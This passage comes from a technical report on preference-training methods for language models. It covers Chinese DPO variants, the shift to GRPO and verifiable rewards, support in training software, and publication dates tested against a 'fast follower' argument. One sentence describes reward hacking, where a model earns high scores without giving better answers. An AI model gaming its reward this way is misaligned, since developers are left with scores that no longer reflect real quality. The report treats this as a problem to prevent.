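DeepSeek LLM, described in January 2024, used plain DPO with preference data covering helpfulness and harmlessness. DeepSeek's own chat models generated the candidate answers. DPO raised the 67-billion-parameter model's MT-Bench score from 8.35 to 8.76 but made little difference on standard benchmarks. DeepSeek switched to GRPO for DeepSeek-V2 in May 2024.

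Alibaba trained Qwen2 (July 2024) with DPO in two phases, first on a fixed set of preference pairs and then iteratively, with a reward model scoring responses. It also used its own online merging optimizer to counter the alignment tax, the tendency of preference training to erode abilities the model already had. A common remedy is to average the model's weights from before and after preference training. The online merging optimizer does something similar at every training step, without changing the loss or the pairs. It combines the DPO update with the difference between the SFT model's weights and the base model's, which favours changes consistent with those made during SFT.

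For Hunyuan-Large (November 2024), Tencent modified DPO by adding an SFT term on the chosen answer to stop that answer's probability from falling. NCA and DPO-Shift address the same problem. Tencent trained on a mix of existing pairs and new ones from the current policy, and kept a moving average of the weights to limit reward hacking, in which a model earns high scores without giving better answers.

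Alibaba trained Qwen2.5 (December 2024) with DPO on mathematics, code, logic and following precise instructions, using about 150,000 preference pairs. The SFT model wrote the answers. Those that passed an automatic or other quality check became the chosen answers, and those that failed became the rejected ones. Alibaba then used GRPO for qualities that had to be scored by a reward model, such as helpfulness and conciseness. Within months, developers were using reinforcement learning instead of DPO for the checkable tasks.

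For Kimi k1.5 (January 2025), Moonshot AI used DPO to shorten the reasoning of a model that solved problems well but at great length. The chosen answer was the model's shortest correct solution. The rejected answers were longer solutions that were either wrong, or correct but at least 1.5 times as long as the chosen one. Moonshot changed only how the pairs were selected and kept the standard DPO loss. It also tried reinforcement learning with a length penalty, which gave better accuracy than DPO for the number of tokens used.

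The main reinforcement learning algorithm of Kimi k1.5 is closer to DPO than its name suggests. It starts from the same formula for the best policy but uses a known reward instead of a preference pair, and trains the policy to make the two sides of the formula agree:

L = ( r(x, y) − τ log Z(x) − τ log( π(y|x) / π_i(y|x) ) )²

Here τ serves the same function as β in DPO, and π_i is the policy at the start of the current round. DPO needs two answers for Z(x) to cancel, whereas Moonshot estimated Z(x) from several sampled answers. According to Pan, Kimi K2 kept this objective.

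Baidu used DPO for some ERNIE 4.5 models (June 2025) and its own method, unified preference optimization, for others. Unified preference optimization adds a DPO-style loss on preference pairs to PPO. The pairs are prepared either before or during training.

None of these five developers named EXO, NCA, TDPO or Step-DPO as its training method. The only separately published Chinese technique that any of them named is the online merging optimizer, which came from the company that used it.

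### GRPO and verifiable rewards

DeepSeek introduced GRPO in February 2024 for mathematics. For each question, the model writes a group of G solutions, and each solution i gets a reward r_i. Its advantage is

A_i = ( r_i − mean(r₁, …, r_G) ) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation. In the earlier example of two right solutions and six wrong ones, the standard deviation is 0.43, so the rescaled advantages are 1.73 for each right solution and −0.58 for each wrong one. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the question teaches nothing.

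Every token in a solution gets the solution's advantage. Let ρ be the token's current probability divided by its probability when the model wrote the solution. Training then maximises, on average over tokens,

min( ρ · A_i, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) · A_i )

minus a KL penalty. The clip function keeps ρ between 1 − ε and 1 + ε. With ε = 0.2, a token in a right solution gets no further push once its probability has risen by 20%, so one batch cannot move the policy too far.

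Training practice changed with DeepSeek-R1 in January 2025. Its sister model, R1-Zero, had no SFT, and reinforcement learning with rule-based rewards alone raised its accuracy on the 2024 AIME from 15.6% to 71.0%. R1 itself was trained in four stages, according to Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a guide to the methods in the company's TRL library: SFT on a small set of long solutions, reinforcement learning for reasoning, SFT on 600,000 reasoning samples from the resulting model and 200,000 other examples, and reinforcement learning for helpfulness and safety. None of these stages is DPO. Alibaba's Qwen3, later the same year, also had no DPO stage, and *What Broke & Why* (2026) points out that it followed much the same order as R1.

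Verifiable rewards removed much of the reason for using DPO in mathematics. Automatic checks can mark any number of new solutions with very little computation, which reduces the need for a fixed set of pairs. Reinforcement learning also benefits more than DPO from additional computation. Lambert's *Lecture 6* describes DPO as moving directly toward the solution implied by its dataset and β, whereas reinforcement learning keeps generating new answers and so can keep improving. Iterative DPO shares that advantage, and the version by Tu and colleagues performed close to reinforcement learning on average, so part of GRPO's success may be due to better software and larger budgets.

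The KL penalty also lost importance. DeepSeek set the penalty's coefficient to 0.001 for R1, and four of the 13 reports that Pan read describe removing the penalty. DPO cannot remove it, because with β = 0 every implicit reward is zero and the loss never changes. Dropping the penalty is reasonable when the reward comes from a reliable check, but it would be dangerous with a learned reward model.

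GRPO still relies on comparing answers. *It Takes Two*, a 2025 paper, reduced the group to two answers and matched the results of groups of 16 with much less computation. When one answer is right and the other is wrong, their advantages are +1 and −1, so the two are in effect a preference pair.

### The reports of 2026

By 2026, the largest Chinese developers had largely settled on a sequence without a DPO stage. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how DeepSeek trained separate specialists for areas such as mathematics and code, each with SFT and then GRPO. It combined more than ten of them into one model through on-policy distillation, which minimises

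L = Σ_i w_i · KL( π ‖ π_i )

where π is the final model, π_i is specialist i and w_i is its weight. The final model writes the text and the specialists supply the probabilities they would have given each possible next token. This is reverse KL, the direction that EXO favours.

Token-level DPO variants are meant to infer feedback on each token from a single label per pair of answers. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model gives this feedback directly on every token the trained model generates, whereas reinforcement learning usually gives one score for a whole answer. But distillation requires a teacher that is already good at the task.

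DeepSeek also found another way to handle open-ended answers, DPO's original purpose. For tasks without an automatic check, the model scores answers against written criteria, and reinforcement learning improves both its scoring and its writing. This continues the idea behind self-rewarding training but drops the DPO loss.

Other developers describe similar sequences:

- Moonshot's *Kimi K2.5* (2026) combines SFT without images and joint reinforcement learning on text and images. For its successor, *Kimi K3* (2026) highlights reinforcement learning for general, agentic and coding tasks. Diogenes, in *Kimi K3*, a set of notes on that report, lists SFT, nine reinforcement learning experts and distillation from several teachers.
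- Kuaishou's *KAT-Coder-V2 Technical Report* (2026) describes five coding specialists, each with SFT and reinforcement learning, followed by on-policy distillation. The company's earlier Keye-VL models had used MPO.
- The Shanghai AI Laboratory, which invented MPO, describes SFT, two parallel kinds of reinforcement learning and on-policy distillation in *Intern-S2-Preview* (2026).
- Zhipu already relied on reinforcement learning for GLM-4.5 in 2025, with two techniques that Pan traces to the DAPO algorithm. DeepSeek cites its successor, GLM-5, for generating reinforcement learning samples while training continues.

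Alibaba's recent published algorithms point the same way. GSPO (July 2025) and SAPO (November 2025) are both modifications of GRPO.

*DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) questions the value of new algorithms in general. DeepSeek deliberately introduced none after pre-training, and credits essentially all of the gains at that stage to larger, more varied and more easily checked tasks. It builds these tasks automatically, each with a problem, an environment and a way to verify the result. This is one company's judgement of its own work, but it fits the results for RLAIF-V and MPO, where better preference pairs helped more than a better loss function.

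### What DPO is still used for

DPO survives mainly where simplicity matters more than the highest possible score. Lambert calls it a path to a solid model but not to the best one, since most large laboratories have the engineers to run methods with higher peak performance. He thinks it works especially well when a model has learned from many different teachers and its behaviour is uneven. The examples he gives are mostly from 2025:

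- The open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3 used DPO on long reasoning texts, after SFT.
- Liquid AI used a length-normalised version for its small LFM2 models, on partly fresh answers, before a final stage of reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.
- NVIDIA used MPO for Nemotron 3, with a reward model that writes out its judgements to score the data.

In these recipes, DPO either replaces reinforcement learning or serves as a step between SFT and reinforcement learning that takes little compute. It is also still useful for reducing hallucination in models that take images as input, and for small specialised projects such as TD-DPO, which Lai and colleagues developed in 2026 for therapy dialogues.

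Even an open project can train a model without DPO. *Rufus-Air* (2026) describes an eight-stage recipe that starts with SFT, then uses reinforcement learning for reasoning, code, instructions and three kinds of agent. The last stage is RLHF, for answers that can't be scored automatically.

### What the training software includes

The August 2026 version of TRL documents four of the Chinese variants. EXO and NCA are ready-made losses. LD-DPO is a separate setting with a suggested α of 0.5. MPO is a weighted mix of three losses that TRL already has.

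TRL implements only the simplified version of EXO, for preference pairs. Hugging Face's *DPO Trainer* notes that the full method uses more than two answers from the SFT model and approaches PPO as the number of answers grows. So the theory applies least well to the version in TRL.

TRL has no entry for the token-level methods TDPO, TIS-DPO or TGDPO, or for the step-level methods Step-DPO, Step-Controlled DPO or SVPO. Its "TPO" is triple preference optimization, which adds a third, ideal answer to each pair, not the tree-based method from Peking University. Its "robust" loss is also a different method from Dr. DPO.

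A missing framework entry matters less for methods that can run on existing code. A developer can run Step-DPO with TRL's ordinary DPO loss by putting the correct steps in the prompt. TDPO needs new code to handle the reference model's full distributions, and TIS-DPO needs new code for its token weights. This fits Pan's finding that frameworks more often include methods that make small changes to an existing loss.

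TRL also supports iterative DPO only partly. It can calculate the loss for each round, but Hugging Face warns that it does not automate the loop of generating new answers and training again. An experimental trainer for online DPO comes closer to automating this loop.

Two Chinese toolkits, LLaMA-Factory and ms-swift, support several preference-training methods, but neither made a Chinese DPO loss its standard option. LLaMA-Factory, which began at Beihang University in Beijing, provides DPO, PPO and three non-Chinese alternatives to DPO: KTO, ORPO and SimPO. Alibaba's ms-swift offers the same methods and GRPO. It builds on TRL's trainers, so its users can also select EXO and NCA.

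Chinese reinforcement learning methods spread much further. TRL added GSPO three days after its paper appeared, and all seven frameworks in Pan's study now include it. All seven also include clip-higher, a part of DAPO that allows larger increases in a token's probability. However, Pan stresses that inclusion shows only what the software can do, not how often people use these methods.

### UltraFeedback and the Qwen models

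The most influential Chinese contribution to DPO may be UltraFeedback, a dataset released in October 2023 by Cui, Yuan and colleagues at Tsinghua and partner institutions. It has about 64,000 prompts, each with four answers from a pool of 17 models. GPT-4 rated every answer for instruction following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness.

Later that month, Hugging Face used UltraFeedback to train Zephyr-β, a chat model. Lambert dates the wide use of DPO from this model. The team used the highest-scoring answer as the chosen one and a random one of the other three as the rejected one. Zephyr-β had 7 billion parameters and scored 7.34 on MT-Bench, compared with 6.86 for Meta's RLHF-trained Llama 2 chat model, which had 70 billion. The Allen Institute for AI also used UltraFeedback for Tülu 2, whose largest version had 70 billion parameters.

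Lambert describes UltraFeedback as the first prominent open set of preferences labelled by a model, and credits it with helping to start the DPO era. It was useful because few groups could afford to collect human comparisons on that scale. Many later tests of DPO variants used it, including those of SamPO and LD-DPO. Almost three years after its release, Hugging Face still used it with a small Qwen model in the introductory example for TRL's DPO trainer. The example for models that process images uses the RLAIF-V dataset. UltraFeedback is only partly Chinese, because an American model supplied the ratings.

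Lifan Yuan and Ganqu Cui co-wrote the NCA paper and led the Eurus project, which in April 2024 released a 70-billion-parameter reasoning model trained with NCA. This overlap probably helped NCA reach a released model. The model is stronger evidence of use than the entry in TRL, but it doesn't show that an independent group used NCA.

Chinese models later became a source of preference data. For Olmo 3, released in November 2025, the Allen Institute took chosen answers from Qwen3-32B and rejected ones from Qwen3-0.6B, a model with about a fiftieth of the parameters. The method, called delta learning, assumes the larger model's answer is better, so nobody has to judge each pair. The institute found that SFT on the chosen answers alone made its model worse, but DPO on the pairs improved it.

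The preference pairs used in delta learning depended on Alibaba having released both a strong and a very weak model from the same family, with weights that anyone could download. The method is American, and the loss was not a Chinese variant.

### How the main variants rate

MPO is the only Chinese variant that shows every sign of changed practice, including use by developers unconnected to its inventors. RLAIF-V has lasted as long, but its clearest use is by its inventors. UltraFeedback also shows every sign, but it is a dataset, not a variant. The table leaves out citations because other researchers have cited every entry. "None known" means that no public evidence of use has emerged, though private use is possible.

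| Variant or dataset | Training software | Use by another group | Released model | In use a year later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF, PRO | Not in TRL | As baselines | No major model known | None known |
| EXO | TRL, ms-swift | In comparisons | None known | None known |
| NCA | TRL, ms-swift | In comparisons | Eurus-70B, from an overlapping group | None known |
| LD-DPO | TRL | None known | None known | None known |
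| β-DPO, Dr. DPO | Not in TRL | In comparisons | None known | None known |
| MODPO | Not in TRL | Adapted to control length | None known | None known |
| TDPO, TIS-DPO, TGDPO | Not in TRL | As baselines | None known | None known |
| Step-DPO | Runs with TRL's ordinary DPO loss | Pairs and loss reused in research | No major model known | In research |
| Online merging optimizer | Not in TRL | None known | Qwen2, Qwen2.5 | None known |
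| Process-based and temporal self-rewarding | Not in TRL | None known | None known | None known |
| RLAIF-V | Dataset in TRL's examples | Mostly its inventors | MiniCPM-V | Yes |
| MPO | TRL | Kuaishou, NVIDIA and others | InternVL3, Keye-VL, Nemotron 3 | Yes |
| D3PO | Not in TRL | In research only | None known | None known |
| UltraFeedback (dataset) | Dataset in TRL's examples | Hugging Face, Allen Institute | Zephyr-β, Tülu 2 | Yes |

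## How soon the variants appeared, and whether they were follow-ups

Most of the Chinese variants modify a method from Stanford, and few changed how developers train models. Readers might conclude that Chinese groups are fast followers, who pick up foreign ideas quickly and add little of their own. Comparing each variant's publication date with that of the right earlier paper can test part of this view.

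### Two delays

The table gives the date each paper first appeared on arXiv, where most researchers in the field post papers before peer review. It compares that date with those of DPO (29 May 2023) and the closest non-Chinese work on the same idea. A negative number means the Chinese paper came first.

| Variant | First version | Days after DPO | Closest non-Chinese work | Days after that work |
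|---|---|---|---|---|
| RRHF | 11 April 2023 | −48 | SLiC-HF, 17 May 2023 | −36 |
| PRO | 30 June 2023 | 32 | DPO, 29 May 2023 | 32 |
| D3PO | 22 November 2023 | 177 | Diffusion-DPO, 21 November 2023 | 1 |
| NCA | 8 February 2024 | 255 | DPO-Positive, 20 February 2024 | −12 |
| TDPO | 18 April 2024 | 325 | *From r to Q\**, 18 April 2024 | 0 |
| Step-DPO | 26 June 2024 | 394 | *Self-Explore*, 16 April 2024 | 71 |
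| LD-DPO | 10 September 2024 | 470 | Park and colleagues, 28 March 2024 | 166 |
| Process-based self-rewarding | 5 March 2025 | 646 | Meta's self-rewarding, 18 January 2024 | 412 |

SLiC-HF, from Google, also trains a model to give preferred answers a higher probability than rejected ones. DPO-Positive, from the American company Abacus.AI, penalises a fall in the chosen answer's probability, the problem NCA addresses. In *Self-Explore* (2024), Hwang and colleagues at the South Korean university KAIST look for the first wrong step in a solution, as Step-DPO does.

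DPO became available to everyone on the same day, so the time from its release to a variant mostly shows how long one of its weaknesses went without a particular repair. The time since the closest foreign work is more useful for judging whether a group borrowed an idea, because the group must have had a chance to see it first.

TDPO took almost 11 months by the first measure, which looks slow, but it appeared on the same day as *From r to Q\**, almost nine hours earlier, so neither group can have learned from the other's public version. Both had noticed that RLHF works on tokens, whereas the original derivation of DPO treats a whole answer as one choice. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues describe this mismatch in the abstract of *From r to Q\**. The two groups dealt with it in different ways.

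D3PO is a similar case. *Diffusion Model Alignment Using Direct Preference Optimization* (Wallace, Dang and colleagues, 2023) introduced Diffusion-DPO one day before Yang and colleagues posted D3PO. Both groups submitted their papers to CVPR 2024, a computer vision conference with a submission deadline of 17 November 2023, so they had written them before either became public. Each group had taken about six months to adapt DPO to image generators.

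Process-based self-rewarding is the clearest follow-up in the table. Zhang and colleagues built directly on Meta's paper, which had come out more than a year earlier. They also borrowed from Step-DPO, so the paper follows Chinese as well as American work.

Song and colleagues had probably begun work on PRO before DPO appeared. PRO came out 32 days after DPO, and a month is very little time to devise a method, train the models and write a paper. In their abstract, they present PRO as an alternative to PPO and do not mention DPO.

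### The fast-follower argument

The argument that Chinese groups are fast followers has three premises:

1. The core idea behind the variants came from abroad.
2. Chinese groups published their variants soon afterwards.
3. The variants added little that was new.

#### Where the ideas came from

DPO came from the United States, so every variant developed elsewhere builds on a foreign method. American variants also start from somebody else's method, so DPO's foreign origin reveals almost nothing about China in particular. The origin of the idea behind each modification is more informative, and there the record is mixed. NCA came out before the closest foreign paper, TDPO and D3PO came out at about the same time as theirs, and Step-DPO, LD-DPO and process-based self-rewarding all had foreign predecessors.

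RRHF appeared 48 days before DPO, so it cannot be a follow-up. It shares DPO's central idea of scoring answers with the model's own probabilities, but it does not derive its method from the goal of RLHF, as DPO does. The dates alone are not evidence that DPO grew out of RRHF.

RRHF had forerunners outside China. In 2022, Google researchers had trained models to rank texts by probability, though without human preferences. In February 2023, chain of hindsight, a method from Berkeley, fine-tuned a model on several of its outputs together with written feedback on them, and did better than RLHF on summaries and dialogue. By the spring of 2023, several groups were looking for alternatives to reinforcement learning, and the RRHF group at Alibaba and Tsinghua was among the earlier ones.

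GRPO is a better example of a method that spread from China to other countries. DeepSeek published it in February 2024, and the French company Mistral used a modified version for its first reasoning model, Magistral, 16 months later, in June 2025. GRPO is not a DPO variant, so it does not contradict a narrow claim about DPO variants, but it is hard to reconcile with a broad claim that Chinese groups only follow in this area.

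Being based on foreign work is a poor test of whether a method is a follow-up. GRPO modifies PPO, which came from OpenAI, so it would count as a follow-up too. Even DPO would count, because researchers already knew the formula for the best policy before Rafailov and colleagues rearranged it.

#### How quickly the variants came

Apart from RRHF and PRO, the variants in the table appeared between 6 and 21 months after DPO. Whether that was quick depends on how long groups elsewhere took.

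A short gap between two papers also makes copying less likely, because the later group had less time to read the earlier paper, run experiments and write them up. D3PO's delay of one day is evidence that its authors worked independently. A delay of several months, such as LD-DPO's 166 days, leaves time for borrowing but doesn't prove it.

#### How much was new

The third premise wrongly equates new ideas with better scores. In independent tests, few Chinese losses clearly improved on DPO, but a method can contain a new idea without raising scores. TDPO, for example, has a new objective with its own derivation, but its advantage over DPO is doubtful. Conversely, MPO adds up three existing losses, and it is the Chinese variant that other developers have used most.

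The idea behind Step-DPO was largely a follow-up to earlier work. Hwang and colleagues had already built training around the first wrong step, and the human labels in OpenAI's PRM800K, from May 2023, stop at the first mistake. Lai and colleagues, who wrote Step-DPO, contributed data and experiments more than theory.

The argument fits Step-DPO fairly well. It fits Process-based self-rewarding only partly, because that paper was a follow-up but a slow one. It does not fit RRHF, D3PO, TDPO or NCA, which appeared either before the foreign work or too soon after it to be follow-ups.

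### The same months, outside China

Chinese groups do not seem to have been unusually fast. Judging by the four best-known losses from outside China, their variants did not appear earlier than comparable ones.

| Loss | Lead institution | First version | Days after DPO | Chinese variant close in time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| IPO | Google DeepMind | 18 October 2023 | 142 | MODPO, 129 days |
| KTO | Stanford University | 2 February 2024 | 249 | EXO, 248 days |
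| ORPO | KAIST, South Korea | 12 March 2024 | 288 | NCA, 255 days |
| SimPO | University of Virginia | 23 May 2024 | 360 | RLAIF-V, 364 days |

People often call these four losses Western, which is wrong for ORPO.

Shared conference deadlines explain a good part of what looks like a race between countries. Researchers in Beijing, Stanford and Virginia submit to the same few conferences, and many post their papers when they submit. EXO and KTO appeared one day apart because both groups were writing for the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), whose deadline was 1 February 2024. SimPO appeared a day after the deadline for NeurIPS, another large conference.

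Small gains are not unique to China either. Meng and colleagues report in their abstract that SimPO beats DPO by up to 7.5 points on Arena-Hard. Gorbatovski and colleagues found a lead of only 2.5 points when they tuned both losses equally on a different model. SamPO's lead shrank similarly.

The type of loss explains the ranking in that comparison better than the country does, so the ranking is weak evidence for the fast-follower view. The two Chinese losses, NCA and ASFT, scored below DPO, but both are pointwise, and the two pointwise losses from outside China, APO-Zero and Cal-DPO, also scored below it. Li's experiment doesn't support a national pattern either, since SimPO, which comes from outside China, ranked last there.

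The foreign variants may differ from the Chinese ones in a way that matters to developers. KTO trains on single answers marked good or bad, so nobody has to collect pairs, and ORPO and SimPO remove the reference model. These changes make the data easier to get or training simpler, which gives developers a reason to try them even if scores stay the same. EXO, β-DPO and TDPO keep the pairs and the reference model and are meant to produce better results. If the results are about equal, developers have little reason to switch. This could explain why even LLaMA-Factory, a Chinese toolkit, supports the three foreign losses rather than the Chinese ones.

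RRHF complicates even that contrast, since it did without a reference model 13 months before SimPO.

### Counts by country

No one seems to have published a count of preference-optimisation papers by country or institution. The lists of methods that researchers chose to compare or mention are a rough substitute. One of the nine losses that Liu, Fang and colleagues tested for their survey is Chinese, as are two of Gorbatovski and colleagues' eight and at least two of Li's 20. In the introduction to their survey, Xiao and colleagues, most of them at Zhejiang University, name IPO, KTO, ORPO and SimPO among the improved versions of DPO, but not EXO, NCA, TDPO or Step-DPO.

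These lists show which methods are well known more than how many were produced. Researchers tend to compare methods that are already in their software and that earlier papers compared, so a loss that became known early stays on the list. Losses computed on whole answers are also more likely to appear, because they can share one dataset. RLAIF-V and Step-DPO could not have been included in Li's experiment.

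A proper count would need a rule for assigning papers to countries and a comparison of Chinese institutions' share of DPO variants with their share of all papers on language models. If both shares were a third, the count would not indicate that these institutions particularly favor follow-up work.

The closest thing to such a count comes from Concordia AI, a Beijing organisation that tracks AI safety work in China. According to the summary of its October 2023 report, reproduced in *New report on the state of AI safety in China*, Chinese laboratories working on how to specify a model's goals mostly used variants of RLHF. Concordia AI identified at least 13 notable laboratories with recent preprints on safety and found that their work differed in some respects from that of leading American and British laboratories. The summary does not separate DPO from other preference training.

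Concordia AI's next report, *The State of AI Safety in China* (2024), counts an average of almost 15 Chinese papers a month on the safety of frontier AI (the largest and most capable models) in the six months to May 2024, up from six a month in the previous seven months. The two periods together produced roughly 130 papers. Alignment was the most common subject, and Concordia AI writes that this work had moved beyond improving RLHF to topics such as groups of interacting models and the social side of alignment.

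The technical section of the report does not mention DPO, although RRHF, PRO, MODPO, D3PO, EXO, NCA and TDPO had all appeared by then. Concordia AI's selection rules probably explain part of this, because they excluded papers on smaller models, and much of the work on DPO losses used models like Pythia and GPT-2. Many of the variants also aim to improve chat answers or mathematics, which few people would count as safety research.

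Concordia AI's method of assigning papers would also give a different list of Chinese variants. It includes papers with a "substantial contribution from Chinese authors" and identifies research groups by the last two or three names on a paper, not by the first author's institution. Most of its 11 key groups are at universities. The 11 include the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which developed MODPO and MPO, and the Tsinghua laboratory whose members worked on UltraFeedback. They also include ByteDance's group, but Concordia AI leaves it off the map of locations because the researchers who did the work were in the United States.

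Output has kept growing, with Concordia AI counting around 36 papers in June 2025 and 57 in April 2026, according to EconoTimes' *China's AI Safety Output Rises, but Independent Funding Remains Unclear* (2026). Each figure covers a single month, and the criteria may have changed between editions, so the rise from 15 is only approximate. Preference training does not seem to drive the interest. The headlines of Concordia AI's newsletter *AI Safety in China* from May to October 2026 concern risk monitoring, open-weight models, export controls and talks with the United States.

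### What publication dates cannot show

Groups can post a paper on arXiv long after finishing the work. ICML accepted TDPO for its 2024 meeting, so Zeng and colleagues must have submitted a full paper by 1 February, 77 days before they posted it. *From r to Q\** went to a different conference, whose deadline was 29 March. TDPO may therefore have been ahead by two months instead of nine hours, though the Stanford group could equally have had a draft since the winter.

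The first version of a paper can also differ a great deal from the current one. NCA dates from February 2024, but its strongest results use UltraInteract, a dataset released that April, so the first version probably did not contain them. The lead institution can change too. Xiong and colleagues' paper on their iterative method had a Chinese lead institution in its first version, which appeared a month before Meta's self-rewarding paper, but an American one in the later version.

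The delay can vary greatly depending on which foreign work is judged closest. Step-DPO came 71 days after *Self-Explore*, but about 13 months after OpenAI's PRM800K, which shares the idea of finding the first mistake but not the DPO loss.

A bigger problem is that the dates show only who published first. Leaving out unpublished work probably biases the comparison in China's favour, because OpenAI and other leading American companies disclose little about how they train their models. One of them may have weighted tokens or compared single steps long before any university wrote about it. A Chinese company could have done the same, but developers such as DeepSeek and Alibaba have described their training in more detail.

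The dates also don't show what the authors knew. Researchers hear about unfinished work in talks, through reviewing and from former colleagues, and the papers on TIS-DPO and process-based self-rewarding both came out of internships at American companies. For a paper like LD-DPO, which came five and a half months after similar work at Stanford, the references and baselines in the first version would be better evidence of influence than the date.
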